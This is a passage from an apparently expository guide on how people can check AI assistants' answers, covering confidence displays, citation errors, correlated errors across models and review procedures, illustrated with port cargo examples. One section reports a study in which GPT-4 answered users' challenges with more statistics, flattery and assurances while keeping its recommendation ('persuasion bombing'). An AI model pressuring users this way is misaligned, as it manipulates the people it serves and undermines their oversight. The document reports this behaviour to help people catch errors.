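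Ganesh and Shokri (2026) similarly found in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that automated hallucination detectors identify inconsistency rather than incorrectness. Such a detector will miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

A second model may not repeat the first one's mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the first one's answer, and reports that this works best when the first model is confidently wrong. But models from different developers share some errors. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that GPT models and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

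### Missing citations and unusual cases

A missing citation is a reasonable warning sign, but how well it predicts errors will vary between assistants. An office can measure this by comparing the error rates of cited and uncited claims in its audit.

Missing citations also raise c, because the reviewer has to find the evidence before comparing it with the claim. Under the rule, a harder check needs a higher p or L to justify it. People may instead skip hard checks because they defer to the AI, which is a worse reason. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, this deference increases as the AI's output becomes harder to corroborate.

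An unusual case should raise p even if the assistant sounds sure. Models are most overconfident on hard questions, and an audit of routine files provides little evidence about rare ones. Staff can define unusual cases in advance, such as a cargo class the station has not handled in the past year, a document in another language or a file much longer than most.

### What people do with a confidence display

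Some interfaces show uncertainty directly, so that users can see where to look. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested how detailed such a display should be. In the experiment, 192 people without medical jobs answered eight difficult medical questions, each shown with an AI answer. Four of the AI answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words. Everyone could open the answer's links or search the web.

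Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the shading reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. People checked less when they saw scores for each step. They opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. No display significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%.

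The step scores did seem to help people choose which answers to check. People who saw them searched the web for about 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones, while the group without a display showed no significant difference between the two. Some of the paper's figures for link clicks are inconsistent, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of showing more detailed scores, because the displays differed in other ways. Each looked different, and the word shading came from the model's internal probabilities while the other scores came from its stated confidence.

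A display had a clearer benefit in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial published in June 2026. The researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases, along with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could choose to consult. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

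The rating was the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green if it reached 100%. Physicians with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, wrong advice had lowered scores by 14 points.

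This result is encouraging, but the interval includes a very small benefit. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain. The total score also doesn't separate catching wrong recommendations from accepting right ones. Errors were probably easier for the lights to flag than they would be in a clinic, because the researchers had inserted them. None of the three models had made these mistakes, whereas the other models may share ChatGPT's real ones.

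The most detailed evidence comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), revised in August 2026. In the first stage, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct judgment, and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates by sorting the model's raw scores into 200 groups and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its group.

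People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI put the probability that it was true at 100% than when it put it at 50%. They still gave the AI's estimates too little weight. Whenever an estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. The researchers attribute this underweighting mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. For instance, 29% of the statements that people rated as certainly false were true. People improved on the AI most when its estimate was near 50%. At 50%, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI.

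In the second stage, about 2,000 other people tried five arrangements. The AI alone would have been right about 73% of the time. The times below are averages over all statements, with zero time counted for those the AI decided.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide and see the exact estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
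| People decide and see one of three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Showing the AI's probability as one of three levels worked as well as showing an exact percentage, so a traffic-light display can be enough if its colors stand for calibrated probabilities. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about cut the time people spent by more than half and raised accuracy, because people had been overruling too many of its correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would perform only slightly better than the AI alone.

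These results apply most directly to decisions where both kinds of mistake are equally serious and the checkers are not experts. A duty officer who has the cargo file has good reason to check even a confident answer, because trusting a wrong one could mean missing lithium batteries. The arrangement also depended on calibration against nearly 42,000 statements with known answers, and few offices have a set like that.

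### Confident errors and green lights

Every method of choosing which answers to check misses the errors that look most like correct answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that small open models had given a probability of at least 95%. It scored methods on how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Repeated sampling scored 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for another. A measure of the remaining uncertainty in the model's final layer did better, at 0.69 and 0.73, but most users of commercial assistants cannot access it.

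A green light on a display can make these errors harder to catch if it stops people from looking. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) observed a similar effect of trust among doctors who made a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's advice and then decided again. When the doctors' trust in the AI was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

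The rule's figures give a rough idea of when a warning light would do more harm than good. Suppose reviewers without the light notice 16% of errors in ordinary reading. With it, they check every flagged answer, find 80% of the errors there, and stop reading the others. They then catch more errors with the light only if it flags more than 20% of all errors (0.16/0.8). If it flags 57%, as in the earlier example, they would catch 137 of the 300 errors, compared with 48 without it. If it flags only 10%, they would catch 24.

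The display's wording can reduce this risk. "No warning found" is more accurate than "verified", because nobody has checked the answer. In the physicians' trial, the display showed green only for a perfect average rating, and it kept a safety warning on the screen even then.

### Random checks of unflagged answers

The remedy is to check some unflagged answers at random. A computer should choose them, because staff would probably pick the ones that look odd or are easy to check. The reviewer should not know that an answer was unflagged, since knowing this could make them less careful.

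In the earlier example, checking 5% of the 8,859 unflagged answers would take 443 checks and cost £4,430. It would catch about five errors and prevent about £1,000 in losses, for a net cost of about £3,400, or 34p for each of the 10,000 answers. These checks fail the cost rule, but the rule depends on an estimate of p that only such checks can test. Without them, an office could believe that 1.5% of its unflagged answers were wrong when the true rate was 10%.

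A smaller sample may be enough to decide whether to change the policy. If a mistake costs £200, checking every unflagged answer becomes worthwhile once more than 6.25% of them are wrong. If about 60 checks (costing £600) reveal no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 6.25%, even if each check misses a fifth of errors. If one error turns up, the office needs about 95 checks in total for the same conclusion. If the true rate is 1.5%, the first 60 checks will reveal at least one error about half of the time, so the office should budget for about 95.

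As with the audit, the office should repeat these checks after each change of model and sample rare but dangerous cases more heavily.

### When there are only minutes to act

Under time pressure, c includes losses from delay as well as staff time. s also falls, because a hurried check reveals less and a check that finishes after an irreversible decision prevents no loss. If there isn't time for every worthwhile check, it is usually best to start with those that prevent the most expected loss per minute, which is p·s·L divided by the time the check takes. The table uses invented figures to apply this rule to three claims in a summary of an approaching ship's file.

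| Claim | p | s | L | Loss prevented | Minutes | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous goods | 3% | 90% | £50,000 | £1,350 | 3 | £450 |
| The berth is deep enough | 2% | 90% | £20,000 | £360 | 1 | £360 |
| Last port of call | 10% | 80% | £500 | £40 | 2 | £20 |

An officer with four minutes should check the first two claims. The third is the most likely to be wrong, but it matters least.

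The station should do this arithmetic before a ship approaches. It can then give the officer a short list of claims to check first, with the place in the file where each answer should be. Preparation matters because hurried users may catch few errors, as in Shaw and Nave's timed puzzles. Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that accepting confident, low-stakes answers without review could also leave more time to check the rest.

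If the officer has no time for even one check, they can still reduce L by choosing an action that is easy to reverse. Holding the ship at anchor for 20 minutes delays it unnecessarily if the summary is right, but leaves time to open page 41.

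## Checking an answer against its sources or with another AI

The most reliable way to check an answer is to compare it with the documents it relies on. Four questions cover most of the ways an answer can go wrong. Software that finds the relevant passages speeds up the comparison with little downside. Asking another AI whether the answer is correct is even faster, but it misses every mistake that both AIs make.

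### Four questions about an answer

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides verification into three steps. The physician first confirms that the cited sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, then that the assistant interpreted them correctly, and finally that the conclusion follows from the combined evidence and suits the patient. Whether a source is itself reliable is a separate question, since an assistant can accurately repeat a bad one.

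In a hypothetical case, a duty officer asks whether an approaching ship needs special precautions. The assistant answers: "The ship can use berth 6 without special precautions. Port rules allow up to 5 tonnes of lithium batteries aboard a ship at an ordinary berth (rules, section 12). The ship will unload 3 tonnes here (unloading list, page 8), and another 4 tonnes will stay aboard for the next port (transit list, page 41). Both consignments are below the limit."

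| Question | What the officer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist and say this? | Opens the three cited passages | All three exist and contain the quoted figures |
| Has the assistant read it correctly, with its limits and exceptions? | Reads all of section 12 and the notes to both lists | The limit covers everything aboard, and no exception applies |
| Does the conclusion follow from all the evidence and fit this case? | Adds up the consignments and searches the file for others | The ship will arrive with 7 tonnes, which is over the limit |
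| Is the source itself trustworthy? | Looks up the current edition of the rules and phones the port of loading | The rules are current and the weights are right |

Every fact in the answer is true, including the last sentence, but the assistant wrongly compared each consignment with the limit separately, when the rule applies to the total. An officer who only clicked on the three citations would have found nothing wrong. Adding up the cited figures would have revealed the error, but not if the assistant had also left out the transit list, so the officer also needs to search the file for evidence that the answer doesn't mention.

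The questions are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and an answer that fails an early one may not need the rest. The order changes for an unfamiliar website, because there is little point in studying a page closely before finding out whether to believe it.

Ashoo calls the source check straightforward and the interpretation check time-consuming, and doubts that anyone has time to check the conclusion. Ashoo asks why a physician would use an AI at all if they have to reconstruct the whole argument. For the duty officer, checking still takes much less time than the original task, because it means reading three passages and doing one addition instead of reading a long file. The time saved can disappear when a recommendation draws on a dozen clinical studies. The user can still have the assistant find those studies, but should not count its conclusion as time saved.

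### How often citations fail

Checking an answer's sources can also help show whether the rest of the answer is reliable. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 answered 159 of 203 orthopedic exam questions correctly. The researchers checked the references in 88 answers, half of them right and half wrong, and found invented or misrepresented references in 50% of the wrong answers and 15.9% of the right ones. If those rates held across all 203 answers, an answer with a bad reference would be wrong about 47% of the time, and one with sound references about 14% of the time. A bad reference is therefore a good reason to check the rest of an answer, but an answer with sound references can still be wrong.

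Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, studied citations on a much larger scale. They put 11,200 real questions from online forums to ten AI models with web search and retrieved the source text for 761,495 of the citations. An AI judge compared each citing sentence with its source. In 30.6% of cases, the sentence distorted the source or had no basis in it. In 27.1%, the type of source was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. In 5.1%, the source's purpose conflicted with the question, as when a promotional page was cited for a fact.

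These failures were largely independent, so passing one test was weak evidence of passing the others. About 53% of the citations failed at least one test, as calculated from the published figures. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time and misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. An office that knows which error its own tool makes more often can spend more time checking for it.

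The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the cited pages. They also scored suitability by type of source, so an accurate blog post by a specialist could count as a failure. Some of the apparent fabrications may be due to software extracting a page's text badly. GPT-4o-mini's judgments matched those of human annotators well, but the researchers compared them on samples of only 200 citations per test.

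### An unsupported statement can still be right

Ashoo also cites a study in which the evidence supported only 60–65% of AI-generated medical statements. That study, *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026), covers a narrower task than treatment advice. Three models assessed 97 published clinical trials for risk of bias by answering standard questions, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups. For each answer, software retrieved the five most relevant passages from the trial report, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported the model's answer and explanation.

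The models' conclusions were right far more often than the retrieved passages supported them. GPT-5's overall conclusions about the trials all agreed with those of human reviewers on the direction of the risk, but the passages supported only about 63% of them. Someone who rejected every unsupported conclusion would therefore have had a false rejection rate, in the terms used earlier, of about 37%.

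A statement can also lack support without being fabricated. The judge had only five short passages, and the support rate had risen substantially as the researchers increased the number from one to five, so it would probably have risen further with more. Some risk-of-bias answers also depend on what a report leaves out, so there may be no passage to quote. A reviewer who finds no support in the first few passages should search the whole document before rejecting the statement.

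### Why the presence of citations proves little

Citations make people trust an answer more, even when they are invalid. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults and randomly varied the design of the results. Reference links raised people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them. Invalid links, some broken and some made up, raised both as much as valid ones did. The effect was larger among people with less education.

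In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and added zero, one or five citations to the answers. Some participants saw citations randomly chosen from those for other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. Five citations didn't increase trust more than one did.

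Participants checked a citation in fewer than 10% of the answers that included one. Those who checked reported less trust. Checking may have exposed problems, or people who already had doubts may be more likely to check.

In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of which AI search answers people prefer, irrelevant citations made an answer almost as attractive as supporting ones did. Citations that contradicted the answer had no significant effect, which suggests that few people had read them.

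These results can be reconciled with the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, in which sources made people rely less on wrong answers. That experiment measured reliance, while these studies measured trust ratings. A person can give a cited answer a higher trust rating at a glance and still reject it after opening the source. Citations are therefore useful when a reviewer opens them, but merely counting them is misleading.

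### The whole document, a few passages or an explanation

Opening a source can mean reading a long document, so many tools offer something shorter to check. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares these options most directly. In the study, 162 members of the US public judged whether an AI had correctly extracted 15 details from three articles about threatened animals. The details ranged from the location of a study to its main finding. The researchers had replaced an average of 30% of the answers with plausible false ones.

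One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the last saw an AI model's explanation. The detection and false rejection rates below are calculated from the published figures, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
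| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Detection rate | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False rejection rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Passages cut checking time by more than a quarter, with comparable accuracy. Explanations cut it by nearly half, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But people with explanations caught significantly fewer of the wrong answers than either of the other groups. They were just as confident in their judgments and had more trust in the AI that produced the answers.

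Overall accuracy hides the errors people missed with explanations because explanations also led them to accept nearly all the right answers. The effect would be stronger with a more accurate assistant. If only 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong and people's detection and false rejection rates stayed the same, overall accuracy would be about 89% with the whole article, 84% with passages and 92% with explanations. An office that chose its tool by overall accuracy would therefore pick explanations, even though people using them would miss 59 errors, compared with 26 for those with the article and 19 for those with passages.

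People who saw passages had the opposite problem and rejected more right answers. Irons and colleagues suspect that participants tended to reject an answer when the passages weren't enough to confirm it. Opening the full document before rejecting an answer would probably prevent many of these mistakes, though the experiment did not test using both.

The type of answer mattered too. For short facts, such as a location, all three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries that drew on several parts of an article, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations and somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though the second difference could be chance. A three-paragraph passage may be too short to check a conclusion, even though it is often enough to check a date.

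The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. The researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, although some of its explanations disputed the answer. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, which made an argument for the answer look like an independent review. An explanation from a model that had looked for faults might have done less harm. Still, many assistants explain their own answers when asked, and Ashoo points out that these explanations are generated text and may not show how the model reached its conclusion.

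### When explanations help

Explanations help in some conditions. In an earlier experiment, *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to identify people's professions from short biographies. A simple AI model suggested an answer for each biography. Half of the participants also saw the words that had most influenced the suggestion highlighted. The researchers measured how hard each biography was by how much people disagreed about it without the AI.

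The highlights reduced overreliance on the AI when the biographies were easy. The benefit faded as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights may have increased overreliance. To notice that the AI has relied on an irrelevant word, readers must already be able to tell whether a biography describes a surgeon or a professor.

Irons and colleagues extend this finding from highlighted words to written explanations, with less favorable results. Explanations did not affect accuracy on simple answers and reduced it on complex ones. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they also tested an alternative, which was to show readers passages with evidence from outside the model. With these passages, people could catch an error without already knowing the answer.

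However, Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance on harder tasks. The tasks were mazes, where a person can follow a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't determine whether explanations help. They probably help most when they make the answer easier to test. For example, "The total is 3 + 4 = 7 tonnes, from pages 8 and 41" gives the user a sum and page numbers to check, unlike a paragraph about why the ship is low-risk.

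### Reading about a source instead of reading it

Judging whether a source is trustworthy requires a different technique, because a page's own text is poor evidence of its reliability. Professional fact-checkers use lateral reading. They look quickly at an unfamiliar page, then open new browser tabs and search for what others have written about the organization behind it.

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University identified the technique in a 2017 study, *Lateral Reading*. They watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. In one task, participants compared pages from two groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for US children's doctors, while the American College of Pediatricians is a much smaller group that broke away from it over social issues. All the fact-checkers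 judged the Academy more reliable. Historians often considered both sites reliable, and most students preferred the College's.

The historians and students tended to stay on the page and judge it by its design, references and web address, all of which an organization can choose. The fact-checkers read less of each page and reached better conclusions faster. The groups were too small to show how much of the fact-checkers' advantage came from this habit and how much from experience, but other researchers have since run trials in which they teach the habit.

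Lateral reading suits AI answers with web citations because search tools often cite sources the user has never heard of. In Seo and colleagues' data, 29% of citations led to blogs or social media and 21% to companies, while official institutions and research together made up about 26%. A user who searches for an unfamiliar source should open the pages in the results rather than rely only on any AI summary above them, which may repeat the source's description of itself.

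The technique works less well on internal documents, such as a shipper's cargo list, because nobody has reviewed them online. The nearest equivalent is to ask someone who doesn't depend on the shipper's word, such as staff at the port that loaded the containers.

### Challenging the same assistant

Asking the AI "are you sure?" is easier than any of these checks, but the reply is weak evidence. The Harvard study mentioned earlier, *GenAI as a Power Persuader* by Randazzo and colleagues, shows one way the reply can mislead. According to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment.

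When consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, the model typically produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but kept the same conclusion. With further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and recommend checking facts outside the chat.

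Downes, a commentator on education and technology, objects that the model was out of date and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. *Judge first, then ask* reports that the consultants used a version from April 2023, so the first objection is hard to dispute. The second matters more for interpreting the results, because if several brands were defensible, a model that kept defending its choice was not necessarily resisting correction. The study is better evidence of how GPT-4 argued than of how often it persuaded people to abandon a correct answer.

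Kumaran and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. The models became more confident in an answer once they had given it, which made them reluctant to change it. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. An assistant may therefore keep a wrong answer or drop a correct one.

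A more useful follow-up is to ask for something the user can check elsewhere, such as the exact sentence that supports a claim and its page number. The user can then open the page and judge the claim by the source instead of by how persuasive the assistant is.

### Asking a second model

A second model has no earlier answer of its own to defend, but it may make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is:

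p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. A second model answers the same questions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer looks only at the questions where the two disagree.

| Correlation between errors | Assistant's errors exposed | Errors that both make | Right answers questioned | Error rate where the models agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
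| 0 (independent) | 95 | 5 | 45 | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 79 | 21 | 29 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 62 | 38 | 12 | 4.1% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5.3% |

If the two models' errors are independent, the second model misses only 5 of the assistant's 100 mistakes. At a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers, it misses 21. At the maximum possible correlation, the second model makes only mistakes that the assistant also makes, and it misses 50. Even then, the second model is useful in this example because it is more accurate than the assistant.

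Checking an answer with a model from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true-or-false claims, examining both their internal activity and their written answers. On one internal measure, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and on another measure it rose slightly.

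The second model's accuracy matters as well as its independence. In the example with a correlation of 0.25, halving the second model's error rate would cut the hidden errors from 21 to about 14, while lowering the correlation to 0.15 instead would cut them to about 15. A weak model from a different company can therefore be a worse checker than a strong one from the same company.

Using models from different companies also doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' wrong answers and found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

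### Larger panels of models

Adding more models brings rapidly diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, k votes whose errors have an average correlation of φ carry as much information as k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] independent votes. The nine models' votes were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes.

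When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

The test may exaggerate how often models share mistakes. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about. On these ambiguous sentences, nine models that differ from the majority may share a reasonable reading rather than a mistake.

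Math problems leave less room for interpretation. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 competition problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). That is more than twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Voting can't recover a right answer that none of the models gave. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make it look as if every model had failed, but Chen found similar results on programming tasks. On the study's tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat using the best single model.

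The three-model traffic light helped physicians, and *The Decision to Verify* found a link between consulting other AIs and accuracy, but neither result shows how much a panel of AIs helps with ordinary errors.

### Better jobs for a second model

Most of these tests used short questions that the models answered without a source file. A second model is probably more useful when it has the file and a narrow task. If the duty officer asks it whether the first answer is right, it may, like the first model, compare each consignment with the limit separately instead of adding up the weights. The officer can instead ask it to list every mention of lithium batteries with the page and weight, then open the pages and add up the figures. The model then serves as a search tool, much like the passages in Irons and colleagues' experiment, and the officer makes the judgment.

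Liang and colleagues' procedure shows that software can do part of this checking at scale. It took between 50 and 158 seconds per trial report to assess the report and then check the assessment against retrieved passages. The results also depended on which model did the checking. When an older model replaced GPT-5 as the judge, it dismissed many more items as outside the scope of the passages instead of deciding whether the passages supported them, so an office that uses an automated checker needs to audit the checker as well.

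Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that works even when nobody knows the right answer. The user asks a model separately whether a claim is true and whether its opposite is true, for example "the ship carries more than 5 tonnes of batteries" and "the ship carries 5 tonnes or less". If the model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong. If two models each answer yes to both, they share an error that the user would miss by checking only whether the models agree.

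After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers. In the rest, both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. A contradiction is therefore a reliable sign of a problem, but consistent answers are only weak evidence that the models are right.

### Reviewing an agent's plan

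Some agents show a plan before they start work. There may be no source passage to compare the plan with, so the reviewer has to judge whether it fits the request and takes a sensible approach.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make that review more careful. The 214 participants used AI for writing tasks, such as a report based on product reviews, and saw both a plan and a draft. Before deciding whether the draft was ready, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions. Others considered how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither.

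Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Combining this with what-if questions was no better and may have been worse. But participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so an office that asked its staff to choose between the two exercises could pick the less effective one. The experiment covered writing tasks, and agents that send messages or change records may need other checks as well.

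Suppose a coastguard officer's AI agent proposes to search a year of port records, list the ships that declared lithium batteries and email new safety rules to their operators. The plan assumes that the records are complete and include cargo in transit, that ships declare all their batteries and that the email addresses are current. The officer can test the first two assumptions by looking up a ship known to have carried batteries in transit. If that ship is missing from the records, the list and the emails will miss others like it.

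The best time to find this out is before the agent acts, because nobody can take back an email after an operator has read it. The officer can have the agent stop and show its results before any step that is hard to reverse. Afterward, the officer should compare the log of what the agent did with the approved plan.

### Reviewing a long report

A 40-page report is too long for a reviewer to ask all four questions about every claim. Most of the experiments above used short answers, so the advice for long reports is based more on reasoning than on direct tests.

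It makes sense to work backwards from the recommendation. If a report recommends closing a berth, the reviewer can list the few claims that would change the decision if false, and ask all four questions about each. The reviewer can then check the figures that feed into later calculations. Recalculating a total also catches errors that checking citations would miss, such as adding figures for different years.

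A random sample of the remaining claims gives a rough idea of the report's quality. If 3 of 60 claims are wrong, a random sample of 10 has a 43% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 20 has a 71% chance. A clean sample of 10 is therefore weak evidence that the report has no errors. One serious error in the sample is a good reason to check everything or send the report back.

At the speeds in Irons and colleagues' experiment, checking all 60 claims would take about 33 minutes with retrieved passages and 46 minutes with the full text. The participants read short articles for a general audience, so a technical file would take longer. Retrieved passages should be enough to check most individual facts, but the full text is worth the extra time for conclusions that combine several parts of the file.

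None of these checks finds what the report has left out. To find omissions, the reviewer needs a list of what the report should cover, drawn from the original request and the contents pages of the source files. A section on berth safety that never mentions batteries may contain no false statements, but comparing it with the list will show that they are missing.

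## Warnings, training and the order of work

The checks described so far work only if people carry them out, and many people don't. An organization can have users judge a case before they see the AI's answer, delay or withhold the answer, warn users about errors, or train them. Delays and warnings have reduced overreliance in experiments, and having people and AI judge separately has raised average accuracy. The evidence for general training is weaker. In the experiments below that made the comparison, people with AI still did worse than people without it on the cases the AI got wrong.

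### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Users who commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's may be harder to mislead, and a disagreement between the two answers alerts them to a possible error.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements about three crimes and rated the probability of each defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI rated the first two cases correctly and gave the third the opposite of the correct rating. About half the participants rated each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the rest rated it afterwards.

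In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of the people who had not yet seen the rating judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. The people who judged first then saw the rating and could confirm or change their answer. After that, only 43% of them were right, compared with 34% of the people who had seen the rating from the start, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others gave the right answer in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

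The gap between 66% and 37% therefore reflects the effect of seeing a wrong answer, and the order made little difference once everyone had seen it. *Judge first, then ask* cites that gap as a reason to write down one's own answer first but omits the later drop. The first experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit from answering first, since its 9-point difference is compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 25. The second experiment makes a useful benefit less likely.

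Only 25 of the 150 participants in the first experiment endorsed the AI's wrong rating, but another 67 chose "medium", which was also wrong. A reviewer can lose the right answer without accepting the AI's error, for example by changing a correct finding to "unclear" after reading the AI's answer.

When people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, they leave a record that the AI has not influenced. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI as a second opinion on that judgment and having another person or a committee examine any disagreement.

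A duty officer who has not read the cargo file has no judgment to record. The essay *In the AI Era, Reviewing Is Not Independent Judgment* suggests that users can instead list the parts they think are most likely to contain errors. Before opening the summary, the officer could also list what it has to cover, so that the summary doesn't influence the list. This advice is based on reasoning, not an experiment.

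### Letting another person settle disagreements

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines an arrangement much like the one Agudo and colleagues suggest. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

The researchers used ten existing datasets, rather than a new trial, to calculate how the arrangement would have performed. The datasets held more than 41,000 human judgments on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrests. In all ten, the arrangement would have been right more often than people with AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3).

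If a is the AI's accuracy, h is each person's accuracy alone, and all their errors are independent, the arrangement's accuracy is:

a·h + (1 − a)·h² + a·h·(1 − h)

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, the AI is wrong but both people are right, and only the first person is wrong. If each person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the arrangement is right 92.8% of the time. The user in the earlier example, who noticed 16% of the same AI's errors, reached 90.4%. With an AI that is right 97% of the time, the arrangement reaches only 95.0%, so the AI would do better alone.

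Most of the gain in the real data came from people's reluctance to change their minds. When a person was wrong and the AI was right, the person switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time, while a second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, the person kept the right answer 80% of the time, while a second person supported it only 47% of the time.

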